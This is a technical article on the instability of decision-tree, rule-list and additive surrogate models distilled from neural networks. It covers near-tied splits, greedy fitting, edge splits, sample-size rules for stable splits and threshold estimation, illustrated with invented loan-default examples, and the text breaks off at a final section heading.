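# Instability of Decision-Tree, Rule and Additive Surrogates Fitted to Neural Networks

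## How a surrogate is fitted and what can change between fits

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, often a neural network. A neural network computes predictions through layers of numerical weights, too many for anyone to read as reasons. To get something readable, an analyst sends the network a large number of inputs, records the outputs, and fits a small decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a sum of simple curves to the input-output pairs. Researchers call this practice model distillation, with the network as the teacher and the surrogate as the student. The teacher's training is finished before the surrogate is fitted, so the teacher stays fixed throughout.

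However, the surrogate depends on more than the teacher. A refit, which repeats the fitting on the same network with new inputs or another random seed, may produce a tree that splits on different features but predicts about as well. Much of the published evidence on how refits differ comes from experiments whose teachers were random forests (models that combine the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data) rather than neural networks, so it matters which kind of teacher an experiment used.

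### Trees, rule lists and additive models

Take an invented case. A bank has a network that predicts whether a loan will default from the applicant's income and debt ratio, the share of income that goes on debt. A tree fitted to the network might look like this:

```
debt ratio > 0.40?
|-- no:  repay
|-- yes: income <= 30,000?
         |-- no:  repay
         |-- yes: default
```

A prediction starts at the top, the root, and follows the branches down to a leaf. Each point where the tree divides is a node, and the feature and threshold at that node make up its split. A rule list puts the same content in an ordered sequence, in which the first rule that applies settles the matter:

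```
IF debt ratio <= 0.40 THEN repay
ELSE IF income > 30,000 THEN repay
ELSE default
```

The rules in a rule set have no order. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes a form in which a case counts as positive if it satisfies at least one rule.

An additive model gives each feature a curve of its own, the shape function, and adds up the values. For the loans, let the debt curve be 1 above a ratio of 0.40 and 0 otherwise, let the income curve be 1 up to 30,000 and 0 beyond, and predict default when

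score = −1.5 + debt curve + income curve

is above zero. Only an applicant with both high debt and low income reaches 0.5; everyone else stays below zero. Fitted shape functions are usually less blunt than these steps. Here the steps make the tree, the rule list and the additive model agree on every possible applicant.

### The fitting procedure

Tree extraction from neural networks dates to 1995, when Craven and Shavlik introduced the TREPAN algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Many earlier extraction methods produced rules and required a particular network architecture or training method, but TREPAN needs only the network's outputs. Later methods largely follow the same sequence of steps.

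Once the teacher has been trained on real data, the analyst chooses a distribution from which to draw synthetic inputs. The training inputs alone would do, but their number is limited, while the teacher can label as many new inputs as the analyst generates. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its own distribution in the training data, which can yield combinations that no real person has, such as an applicant aged 20 with 30 years in the same job. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs and sample from it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, start from real rows, add random noise to the numerical features and occasionally swap a category for a neighbouring one.

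This choice affects the tree, because a split that separates the teacher's classes well on one population may do so poorly on another. Two analysts with different recipes can get different trees even with unlimited samples. Their trees describe the teacher's behaviour on different populations, so this disagreement is not instability.

Next the analyst generates inputs and labels them with the teacher network to form a pseudo-sample. The labels can be soft, hard or drawn. If the network gives an applicant a 0.7 probability of default, the soft label is the pair of probabilities (0.7, 0.3), the hard label is "default", and the drawn label is picked at random, with a 0.7 chance of being "default". TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues use hard labels, while Zhou, Zhou and Hooker use soft ones.

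In the general form that Vidal and Ferry give, fitting means minimising the mismatch between surrogate and teacher plus a penalty on the surrogate's complexity. Most tree programs simplify this by choosing the best single split at the root, then the best split within each of the two resulting groups, and so on down, without revising earlier choices. An analyst who generates only one pseudo-sample at the start soon runs short of data. With even splits, 10,000 inputs leave 625 at each node four levels down. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the current node. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before every split.

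Finally, the analyst reports fidelity, which measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. For classification, this is usually the share of held-out inputs on which the two agree. Accuracy, by contrast, measures agreement with the true outcomes. Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one layer of hidden units. On heart-disease data, the extracted trees agreed with their networks on 94.1% of test cases; the trees' accuracy was 81.8% and the networks' was 84.5%. Across four data sets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The evaluation covered accuracy, fidelity and tree size but did not compare repeated extractions from the same network.

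High fidelity on test cases doesn't show that a surrogate matches its teacher on other inputs. Vidal and Ferry therefore distinguish empirical surrogates, which match the teacher on a finite set of inputs, from faithful ones, which reproduce it exactly over a whole domain. Faithful surrogates exist for tree ensembles such as random forests, but most surrogates for neural networks are empirical.

### Gini impurity and split gain

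To say which split is best, a program needs a score. The usual one for classes is Gini impurity, which is zero when every case at a node has the same label and grows as the labels mix. If p₁, …, p_K are the shares of the K classes at the node, then

Gini = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²).

The split gain is the fall in impurity that a split achieves, with each side weighted by its share of the cases:

gain = Gini(node) − (n_left / n) × Gini(left) − (n_right / n) × Gini(right).

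Suppose the loan network computes exactly the function of the tree above, and a pseudo-sample holds 1,000 applicants. Half have a debt ratio above 0.40, half have an income of 30,000 or less, and the two features are independent, so 250 applicants get the label "default". At the root,

Gini = 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375.

Splitting on debt puts 500 applicants in a group where everyone repays, with impurity 0, and 500 in a group where half are "default", with impurity 0.5. The gain is 0.375 − 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

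With soft labels, the formula stays the same, but average probabilities replace the class shares. For numerical outputs, programs replace Gini impurity with the average squared distance from the node's mean, as described in *Decision Trees*, the user guide of the scikit-learn software library. With two classes and soft labels, the Gini gain is exactly twice the reduction in average squared distance for either class's probability, so both scores pick the same split.

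### Where the variation comes from

Retraining a network with another seed, or on another sample of the same population, produces a different function, and surrogates fitted to the two networks may differ for that reason alone (network variance). A new training sample also changes any input distribution that the analyst estimates from it.

Once the network is fixed, the largest remaining source of variation between fits is usually the synthetic inputs. Refitting with a fresh pseudo-sample slightly changes the class shares at every node, and therefore the gains of the candidate splits. When two splits have almost equal true gains (a near tie), this small change is enough to alter which one is chosen. The same can happen when choosing between two whole surrogates with almost equal fidelity.

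Labels may add noise of their own. A soft or hard label is fixed once the input is given, whereas a label drawn with probability 0.7 has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) showed in *A statistical perspective on distillation* that the student's objective has lower variance when the teacher supplies the true class probabilities than when the labels are single observed classes. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows from the law of total variance. The variance of a drawn label equals the variance of the probabilities across inputs plus the average of p(1 − p), and soft labels remove the second term. Hard labels remove it too, but they turn probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 into opposite classes, which hides how close the teacher was to its boundary.

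In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) measured how noisy labels affect students by adding random noise to the outputs of regression teachers on housing data and fitting 1,000 students at each noise level. Disagreement among linear students grew roughly in proportion to the variance of the noise, and disagreement among neural-network students grew faster. Averaging k noisy responses per input reduced the noise variance in proportion to 1/k. None of the students were trees, so these figures do not carry over to tree surrogates, but averaging still helps. The average of many labels drawn for one input is close to the soft label, and an analyst who can read the network's probabilities can use the soft label from the start.

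The last source of randomness is the fitting program. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeClassifier*, the program shuffles the features at every split and chooses at random when several splits improve the score by exactly the same amount. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable, but the choice between tied splits is still arbitrary. Bastani and colleagues assume in their theory that exact ties don't occur, because they consider them very unlikely in practice. That assumption is reasonable for continuous features but less safe for yes-or-no features and small nodes, where two features can divide the cases identically.

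Surrogate-fitting variance is the variation among surrogates of one fixed teacher, produced by the synthetic inputs, the labels and the program's seed. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, call it Monte Carlo variability and note that a large enough pseudo-sample controls it, while reducing uncertainty about the teacher requires more training data. That is true of uncertainty due to the data, but averaging several networks would also reduce variation due to the training seed, although the average is a new teacher. Separating surrogate-fitting variance from variance between teachers requires a nested design, with several surrogates fitted to each of several networks.

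### Same function, different tree

Refits can differ in two respects. Structural stability is the tendency of refits to put the same features, thresholds or rules in the same places. Functional stability is the tendency of refits to give the same predictions, whatever they look like inside. Here is the loan tree again with its questions in the other order:

```
income <= 30,000?
|-- no:  repay
|-- yes: debt ratio > 0.40?
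         |-- no:  repay
         |-- yes: default
```

Every applicant's prediction stays the same with this tree, but a reader who assumes the root is the most important feature will now name income instead of debt. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair of trees, both computing "X1 and X2", to show that standard importance scores change between trees with identical predictions.

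In the loan example, chance determines whether the tree splits first on income or debt, because by symmetry both root splits have the same true gain, 0.125. A pseudo-sample with 490 high-debt and 510 low-income applicants, including 250 who are both, gives debt a gain of 0.130 and income a gain of 0.120. If the two counts were swapped, income would have the higher gain. A larger sample does not make the order stable, because the true gains are equal.

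Equivalent trees are common, at least among trees fitted to data without a teacher. McTavish and colleagues listed all small trees whose penalised error lay within a set tolerance of the best. For data on rearrests in the United States, they found about 12,800 such trees, which computed only about 2,100 different functions. For data on who accepts shopping coupons, 666 trees computed only 55. Their test reduces each tree to a minimal logical formula and compares the formulas. Marques-Silva (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, showed that this reduction can take exponential time and can return a wrong answer unless two conditions hold. Equivalence can instead be tested by comparing the leaves of the two trees directly, which Vidal and Ferry note takes only polynomial time.

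Two trees can also share a structure but treat some inputs differently. Zhou, Xu and Hooker count two trees as having the same structure if they use the same feature at every node, whatever the thresholds. Under this definition, a loan tree that splits income at 30,000 matches one that splits it at 45,000, even though the two trees treat everyone with high debt and an income between those thresholds differently.

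### When instability matters

How much this matters depends on what the tree is for. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker distinguish a tree that replaces the teacher from one meant to reveal something about it. A tree that replaces the teacher explains its own predictions correctly even if chance shaped its structure, because each prediction is made by following a path through the tree. In one of their examples, they derived such a tree from a random forest trained on 836 answers to an 88-question depression screening. The tree needs at most five questions per patient and retains 90% consistency. If a refit produced five other questions that worked as well, a clinic could use either version.

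In their other case, they fit a tree to a random forest that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, so that someone could examine the tree for explicit racial bias. The forest still makes the predictions, and the tree is used to explain them. They require such an explanation to be reproducible, and their method tests each split for this before making it. This requirement is fair, because if one refit splits on race and the next on a feature that correlates with race, an auditor who sees a single tree may clear or accuse the forest depending on the seed. Measuring fidelity would not reveal the problem, since both trees could match the forest equally well.

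## Why small changes in the data can produce a different tree

A greedy tree algorithm chooses each split in turn and never revises it. CART, which scikit-learn implements and most of the theory concerns, is greedy. A new pseudo-sample shifts the estimated gains only slightly, but a greedy algorithm picks the split with the largest estimated gain whether it leads by 0.001 or 0.1, so a slight shift can change the split when the lead is small.

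### A near tie at the root

Suppose a network predicts loan defaults from three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant missed a payment last year (A), whether the applicant's credit cards are near their limit (B), and whether the applicant has a low income (C). Each is true of half the applicants. Income is independent of the other two, but A and B agree for 80% of applicants. The network gives these probabilities of default:

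| Applicants | Share | Low income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 40% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| A only | 10% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| B only | 10% | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 40% | 0.34 | 0.04 |

On average, the probability is 0.740 for applicants with A and 0.250 for those without. For B, the figures are 0.738 and 0.252. When a split divides a node in half, its Gini gain is half the squared difference between the two probabilities, so A has a true gain of 0.120 and B has 0.118. Income's true gain is much smaller, at 0.055.

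A pseudo-sample gives only estimates of these gains. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker show that the difference between two estimated Gini gains is approximately normal in large samples, with a variance proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of inputs in the sample. With soft labels from this network, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.2/√n.

With 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.0063, three times the true gap of 0.002. B is then the root in about 38% of fits, and two independent fits have different roots about 47% of the time (2 × 0.38 × 0.62). With 100,000 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.00063, and B is the root in only about 0.1% of fits.

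Correlated features make near ties like this common. A and B have similar gains because they divide most applicants in the same way, and almost all of the difference in gain comes from the 20% who have one without the other. If that share fell to 5% and the probabilities stayed the same, the true gap would shrink by about 70% but the noise by only about 40%, so it would be harder to tell which feature gives the better split.

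### What the switch changes lower down

Once the root has changed, different applicants reach each child node. After a split on A, most of what B could add is already in the tree, so B's gain in each child is only 0.029, and income wins with 0.055. After a split on B, the same thing happens to A. If the analyst limits the tree to two levels, the two refits look like this, with a probability of default at each leaf:

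```
Refit 1                        Refit 2
missed payment?                cards near limit?
|-- yes: low income?           |-- yes: low income?
|        |-- yes: 0.91         |        |-- yes: 0.90
|        |-- no:  0.57         |        |-- no:  0.57
|-- no:  low income?           |-- no:  low income?
         |-- yes: 0.42                  |-- yes: 0.42
         |-- no:  0.08                  |-- no:  0.09
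```

One tree omits card debt and the other omits missed payments. Each matches the network's most likely class for 90% of applicants, but their predictions differ from each other for 20%. With a third level, each tree could split on the feature it lacks, and both would reproduce the network exactly. The depth limit keeps the surrogate readable, but here it also causes trees that order their splits differently to make different predictions.

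The rest of a tree can change even when the feature at its root stays the same. Lu and Lee (2022) explain in *Distillation Decision Tree* that each split depends on which inputs reach its node, and that the splits above determine those inputs. If the root threshold for income moves from 30,000 to 31,000, slightly different applicants reach both children. This alters the gains there and can change which split is chosen when two are nearly tied. The children's thresholds also have variation of their own, and both kinds of variation affect the nodes below. Lu and Lee conclude that variance grows quickly with depth, so a small shift at the root may change which feature a node uses several levels down. They support this with a diagram and reasoning rather than a measurement. The reasoning applies to any fixed teacher, although the teacher in their simulation was a random forest.

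Deeper nodes also have less data. If two features were as close as A and B at a node two levels down, with 250 of the 1,000 inputs, the tree would split on the worse one about 44% of the time. TREPAN draws new inputs to fix the shortage, but they still come from a region defined by earlier splits.

Even if each split is unlikely to change, the risks add up over a whole tree. A tree with three full levels has seven splits, and if each has a 95% chance of recurring given that the earlier ones did, the complete structure recurs about 70% of the time. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker note that explanations of individual predictions usually refer to the bottom of the tree, where the structure varies most.

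### Breiman's account of instability

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a fitting procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces. He classed CART as unstable, along with choosing a subset of variables for a linear regression. He classed ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients and drops none, as stable.

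A tree chooses the split with the largest gain, so a tiny change in the data can switch the choice between two splits when their gains are nearly equal. Subset selection in regression has the same kind of jump. When the variables are uncorrelated, it keeps a coefficient in full if its estimate is above a cut-off and otherwise sets it to zero, so a tiny change near the cut-off adds or removes a whole variable. In the same setting, ridge regression multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, so a tiny change in the estimate stays tiny.

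Breiman also showed that models with similar training errors can still differ in true error. He simulated 60 cases with 30 variables, left out each case in turn and selected a six-variable regression from the rest. The true errors of the 60 resulting models were spread about ten times as widely as their training errors.

His definition concerns predictions, so it corresponds to functional rather than structural stability. A procedure would count as stable under this definition even if it alternated between two trees that make the same predictions, one with debt at the root and the other with income.

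Averaging models fitted to different random samples reduces error most where their predictions vary most. For any one input, the expected squared error of a single such model equals the squared error of the average model plus the variance of the individual predictions around that average, and averaging removes the variance. In *Bagging Predictors* (1996), Breiman resampled the training data, grew 50 classification trees and combined their predictions by vote. Compared with a single tree, this cut the error rate by 6% to 77% on eleven data sets. Averaging 25 regression trees cut squared error by 21% to 46% on five others. These trees were trained directly on data, without a teacher model.

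The same thing happens with the two loan trees. An applicant with a low income who missed a payment but has plenty of card credit left gets a probability of 0.91 from one tree and 0.42 from the other. The average, 0.66, is closer than either to the network's 0.73. The averaged probabilities give the same most likely class as the network for every applicant, whereas each tree alone does so for 90% of them.

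However, the average has no root and no single path to follow. Breiman conceded that "stabilized predictors lack simplicity" and left open whether a more stable single-tree version of CART was possible.

### Splits near the edge of a feature's range

When no split has much true gain, greedy trees tend to cut off a few inputs at one end of a feature's range, which statisticians call the end-cut preference. If the labels are pure noise, the expected estimated gain is the same at every threshold, but the estimates at neighbouring thresholds are more alike in the middle of the range than near its ends. Moving one input from one group of 500 to another hardly changes either average, while adding a fourth input to a group of three can change that group's average a great deal. The thresholds near the ends therefore give a larger number of nearly independent chances of a high estimated gain, and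 the highest is usually found there.

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Tian (2022), in *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning*, analyze how lopsided these splits are when the true function is constant and the labels are noisy. Their result implies that, in large samples, there is at least an 18% chance that one child receives fewer than √n of the n inputs, which means fewer than 100 when n is 10,000. They conjecture that the true probability is 50%. Xu, Cai and Tan (2026), in *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART*, extend the finding to functions that vary within the node, as long as the variation is small enough relative to the noise.

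Features with a strong signal are split differently. *The effect of splitting on random forests* (Ishwaran, 2014) shows that for a straight-line function of an evenly spread feature, the best split is exactly in the middle, and that for curved functions the splits follow the curvature. Where the function is flat, even an important feature can be split near its edge.

Ishwaran argues that splits near the edge of a feature's range are good for random forests, because a bad split there leaves most of the data together and a deep tree can recover further down. This is reasonable for a tree with hundreds of nodes, but a surrogate with three or four levels has little room to recover. *Stabilizing the Splits through Minimax Decision Trees* (2025) also describes how one tiny child node can lead to a series of uneven leaves. The larger problem for someone reading the surrogate is that noise determines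 both which feature is split and at which end of its range, so the next refit may well cut off a different group.

It is less clear whether this applies to surrogates, because the theorems of Ishwaran and of Cattaneo and colleagues assume noisy labels, and the network's soft and hard labels are not noisy. If the network's output is constant within a node, every split has zero gain, and no noise makes one split look better than another. Lu and Lee prove that with a deterministic teacher, the chosen threshold converges to the best one as the pseudo-sample grows, if there is a single best threshold.

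Their proof, though, treats the label as a function of only the feature being split. A network's output depends on other features too, so two applicants with the same income can get different labels if their debts differ. When the program scores splits on income, this variation acts like noise. In the extreme case, the network ignores a feature that is independent of all the others. Sorting the inputs by that feature puts their labels in random order, which is the pure-noise case.

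The tree will usually split on a feature that matters rather than on such a feature, but not when the network relies on an interaction. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard, where the label is 1 if two features are on the same side of their midpoints and −1 if they are on opposite sides. Neither feature alone predicts the label. Their example adds noise to the labels, but the problem remains without it, because sorting by either feature still gives a random sequence of 1s and −1s. Every possible first split has a true gain of zero, so even an unlimited pseudo-sample would not identify a best one. Edge splits can therefore occur with a deterministic teacher when the features interact in this way. These theorems can't establish how often they occur in surrogates of real networks, which is an empirical question.

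Pruning the tree afterwards doesn't necessarily help. In a simulation with a smooth version of the checkerboard and 1,000 noisy observations, Cattaneo and colleagues found that pruned trees still predicted poorly near the edges. Xu and colleagues instead recommend that a node not be split when its best estimated gain, weighted by the node's share of the data, falls below a threshold. The noise in this weighted gain is about the same size at every node, so one threshold can serve the whole tree. A minimum leaf size, a common alternative, prevents tiny leaves but still allows splits on irrelevant features. On the checkerboard, however, a rule based on the gain would stop a greedy tree at the root, and the resulting surrogate would give no information about the network.

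### Whether optimal trees escape the problem

An exhaustive search would solve the checkerboard, because it scores whole trees and would find the one that splits at both midpoints. But several trees may have almost the same estimated score, so a small change in the data can change which one is chosen. Breiman defined his tree procedure as the exact best fit among all trees with a given number of leaves, and he still classed it as unstable. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, also trace instability to many models with similar predictive power "crowded together". They report that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable, though they studied trees fitted to health-care data rather than to a teacher.

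The loan network shows why the improvement may be modest. Six two-level trees come within 0.002 of the best total gain, and they compute four different functions, because a tree that starts with income can use missed payments on one side and card debt on the other. All six agree with the network on 90% of applicants. With 1,000 inputs, exhaustive search would make the choice of function less stable, since two searches would return different functions about 57% of the time, compared with 47% for two greedy fits. The predictions would be somewhat more stable, with two exhaustive searches classifying about 7% of applicants differently on average, compared with 9% for two greedy fits.

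*Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) tested whether globally optimised trees are more stable than greedy ones, using simulated survival times and again no teacher. Global optimisation could help because it can include splits that don't look best locally, or hurt because it has many more configurations with which to overfit. The study scored the structural similarity of pairs of trees trained on separate samples. With more than 1,000 observations, the optimised trees were the most similar on average, though only slightly more stable than the greedy ones overall. In the smallest samples, one of the greedy methods scored higher because it produced smaller trees. Trees trained on 100 or 200 observations were also more alike, and less accurate, than trees trained on 500, so a high similarity score can mean that the trees are too small.

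More data does not make greedy trees converge to optimal ones. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (2024) compared the two and found cases in which additional data left the greedy choices unchanged and only made them more certain. In one synthetic test, the true tree and the optimal tree both had eight leaves, but CART needed 11 to match the optimal tree. An analyst who can generate unlimited pseudo-samples may therefore get the same greedy surrogate every time, even though a smaller tree would match the network just as well.

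## How many synthetic samples a stable split needs

An analyst who can query the network freely can settle most near ties between features by drawing more inputs. The number of inputs needed depends mainly on the gap between the true gains of the two best features. A numerical feature also needs a threshold, which can keep changing between refits even with many more inputs than it takes to settle the choice of feature.

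### Choosing between two features

In the loan network with features A (a missed payment) and B (cards near their limit), the true gains differ by 0.002. Let D be the estimated gain of A minus that of B in a pseudo-sample of n inputs. In large samples, D behaves like an average of one number per input:

2(m_A − m_B)(2y − m_A − m_B).

Here y is the input's soft label, m_A is the average label on its side of the A split, and m_B is the average label on its side of the B split. For the 80% of applicants on whom A and B agree, m_A and m_B are almost equal, so the number is close to zero. For the other 20%, it is about +0.45 or −0.45. These numbers have mean d = 0.002, which is the true gap, and standard deviation σ = 0.2. D is therefore approximately normal with mean d and variance σ²/n.

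Zhou, Xu and Hooker derive a sample-size rule from this kind of approximation. They compare whole surrogates by average loss, but the argument needs only a difference that is roughly normal, so it also works for split gains. Suppose one pseudo-sample shows a gap of d in favour of A. A second, independent pseudo-sample will show some other gap, and the difference between the two gaps has variance σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n. They therefore treat the second gap as normal with mean d and variance 2σ²/n. The chance that it favours B is then

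P(Z > d√n / (σ√2)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. To keep this chance below α, the analyst needs

n > 2z²σ² / d²,

where z is the value that Z exceeds with probability α. For a 5% risk, z is 1.645, and with σ = 0.2 and d = 0.002 the rule gives about 54,000 inputs.

The factor of 2 allows for sampling error in the observed gap, since the analyst doesn't know the true one. An analyst who knew that the true gap was 0.002 could drop the factor and use 27,000 inputs. B would then be the root in 5% of fits, and two independent fits would disagree 9.5% of the time. With 54,000 inputs, those figures fall to 1% and 2%. The rule is therefore conservative when the observed gap equals the true one, and the extra inputs protect against an observed gap that is too large.

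That safeguard is not enough if the first sample is small. With 1,000 inputs, half of all pseudo-samples have a gap of more than 0.0045 in either direction, more than twice the true gap. For a gap of 0.0045, the rule gives about 10,700 inputs, and B would still be the root in about 15% of fits with that many. The analyst therefore has to reapply the rule to each larger sample, as Zhou, Xu and Hooker do, rather than rely on one calculation from a pilot.

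The number of inputs required depends far more on the gap than on the risk. If the gap were ten times smaller, at 0.0002, the rule would require a hundred times as many inputs, or 5.4 million. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% at the original gap raises the requirement only to about 190,000. Extra rivals also add relatively little, because they only reduce the risk allowed for each one. Zhou, Xu and Hooker require the risks from all rivals to sum to less than α. With ten rivals as close as B, each may contribute 0.5%, and the requirement rises to about 133,000.

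All these figures count the inputs that reach the node, so getting 54,000 inputs to a node three levels down a balanced tree requires 430,000 at the root. Drawing new samples at each node, as TREPAN does, takes far fewer network queries, because a program can discard inputs that fail the conditions on the path before querying the network.

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, suggest that 60,000 inputs are generally enough when there are fewer than about 20 continuous features. Their teachers included random forests and a support vector machine. With σ = 0.2 and a 5% risk, gains must differ by at least 0.0019 for 60,000 inputs to distinguish them. Whether 60,000 is enough therefore depends on how close the gains of the best two features are, which the number of features alone doesn't determine.

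### Bounds that avoid the normal approximation

Research on data streams, in which records arrive faster than a program can store them, took a more conservative route. Stream trees learn from real records and have no teacher, but the program faces a similar decision, since it can wait for more data before it commits to a split. Domingos and Hulten (2000), in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, used Hoeffding's bound to decide how long to wait. For an average of n independent numbers that each lie within a range R, the true mean is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

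ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / (2n))

below the observed average. Their program splits once the observed gap between the best two features exceeds ε. The difference between two Gini gains with two classes lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so R is 1. For a gap of 0.002 and a 5% risk, the bound requires about 375,000 inputs.

Hoeffding's bound holds for any distribution within the range, but it requires many samples because it doesn't account for how much the numbers vary. The stream program also misapplied it. Rutkowski, Pietruczuk and colleagues (2013), in *Decision trees for mining data streams based on the McDiarmid's bound*, pointed out that the gain at a node is not an average of values for the individual examples, as Domingos and Hulten had assumed. Gini impurity squares the class shares, so the effect of one example on the gain depends on all the others. The per-input formula for A and B avoids this problem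 only because it is a large-sample approximation.

Their replacement, McDiarmid's inequality, applies to any function of independent examples, as long as replacing one example can change the result only by a limited amount. For the difference between two Gini gains, they bound that change by 8/n. The error margin is then eight times Hoeffding's at R = 1, and the requirement is 64 times as large:

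n > 64 ln(1/δ) / (2d²).

The loan example would need about 24 million inputs. Information gain, which measures impurity by entropy instead of the Gini formula, needs even more, because replacing one example can shift the difference in gain by about (log₂ n)/n, which requires a larger margin. In one of their examples, with eight classes, the leading feature was ahead by 2.29 bits out of a possible 3, and the bound still required 327,742 examples for 95% confidence.

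| Method | Inputs for a gap of 0.002 at 5% risk |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, true gap known | 27,000 |
| Normal approximation, gap observed in one sample | 54,000 |
| Hoeffding's bound, range 1 | 375,000 |
| McDiarmid's bound for Gini gain | 24 million |

Some of the same researchers later went back to a normal approximation. *Decision Trees for Mining Data Streams Based on the Gaussian Approximation*, by Rutkowski, Jaworski and colleagues, derives one for information gain with two classes and gives a case in which it needs almost 4,000 times fewer examples than McDiarmid's bound. This is the sensible choice for a surrogate, because the approximation is unreliable mainly in small samples and an analyst who generates the inputs usually can generate a large one.

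Domingos and Hulten show how the risk at each split builds up along a path, whichever method controls that risk. If each split has a probability of at most δ of differing from the one that unlimited data would give, an input that passes through l splits takes a different path with probability at most lδ. For a three-level tree with a 1% risk per split, this limit is 3%, so two refits would send at most 6% of inputs down different paths, on average. The guarantee is about structure, and it is easiest to meet with yes-or-no features, where two splits on the same feature are always identical.

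### Ties that more data cannot settle

If two features have exactly the same true gain, as income and debt do in the first loan example, d is zero and no sample size satisfies the rule. The analyst can't tell this from the estimated gains. A pseudo-sample of n inputs typically has a gap of about σ/√n, for which the rule requires about 5.4n inputs. A sample of that size typically has a smaller gap, so the requirement rises again. About 2% of samples would satisfy the rule by chance, and the analyst would then accept one of the two features as stable.

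Practical programs therefore need a rule for when to stop sampling. Domingos and Hulten let the user set a tie threshold, and the program splits on the feature with the highest gain so far once ε falls below it. With a threshold of 0.05 and a 5% risk, it would stop at about 600 inputs, where B would be the root of the loan tree in about 40% of fits. They reason that when two gains are so close, it makes little difference which feature the tree uses. This is fair only for a tree that replaces its teacher. Zhou, Xu and Hooker also cap the sample size, and acknowledge that this can compromise stability.

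### Locating the threshold

Thresholds are harder to estimate than features because neighbouring thresholds always have nearly equal gains. If the average label changes smoothly with the feature, the true gain has a rounded peak at the best threshold, and moving a distance t away lowers it by an amount proportional to t². Only the inputs between the two thresholds change sides, so the noise in the comparison is proportional to σ√(t/n), where σ is now the standard deviation of the labels near the threshold. This noise is larger than the true difference until t reaches about n^(−1/3), so halving the error in the threshold takes eight times as many samples.

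Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, proved this cube-root rate for a tree with a single split. Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, confirmed the rate but corrected the distribution of the error. The averages in the two leaves move with the threshold and also converge at the rate n^(−1/3), not at the faster n^(−1/2) assumed in the earlier proof. For a linear response to a uniformly distributed feature, the corrected distribution of the threshold is about 1.6 times as wide.

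In their theorem, the error of the estimated threshold is approximately

n^(−1/3) × (a/b)^(2/3) × C,

where C is a random variable that lies between −1 and 1 about 95% of the time. The noise enters through a² = σ²p, where σ² is the variance of the labels at the best threshold and p is the density of inputs there. The sharpness of the peak enters through

b = |f′|p/2 − (Δp²/8)(1/F + 1/(1 − F)),

where f′ is the slope of the average label at the threshold, Δ is the difference between the two leaf averages, and F is the share of inputs below the threshold. A steep response makes b large and the threshold precise.

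Suppose a network's probability of default is (2x + u)/3, where x is a debt score and u stands for everything else about the applicant. Both are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best first split is at x = 0.5, and with soft labels, 95% of refits place the split within about 0.69/n^(1/3) of 0.5. This margin is ±0.07 with 1,000 inputs, ±0.032 with 10,000 and ±0.007 with a million. A margin of ±0.01 requires about 330,000 inputs.

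Banerjee and McKeague checked their theory on simulated noisy data without a teacher. The response was an S-shaped curve on the interval from 0 to 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 observations, the formula's 95% confidence intervals were 0.21 wide and contained the true threshold 89% of the time. With 1,000 observations, they were 0.097 wide and contained it 94% of the time. The simulation used the true values of a and b, which an analyst would have to estimate.

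Those estimates can be unreliable when the response is nearly flat. The two researchers also used 340 observations to estimate the phosphorus level at which a water plant in the Everglades declines. The estimated threshold was 12.8 parts per billion, but the curve showed no abrupt change there. One method gave an interval from 8.5 to 17.1, and another gave 0.7 to 24.9. They note that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the existing data, fails for thresholds. An analyst with a network can avoid the bootstrap by drawing fresh pseudo-samples and measuring how much the threshold varies across them.

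If the average label jumps at the threshold, the loss from moving the split away grows in proportion to t instead of t², and the same comparison gives an error of about 1/n in the split's location. Banerjee and McKeague warn that confidence intervals built for a jump are too narrow if the curve is smooth. A very steep part of a network's response behaves like a jump in small samples and like a smooth curve once there are enough inputs to resolve the slope.

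Searching for the best threshold also inflates a feature's estimated gain, because the program picks the threshold with the highest gain in the sample. Their results imply that this inflation is of order n^(−2/3) when there is a single best threshold. That is small compared with the n^(−1/2) noise in the gain, so the rule for choosing between features still holds for numerical features in large samples.

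### Whether a deterministic teacher removes the noise

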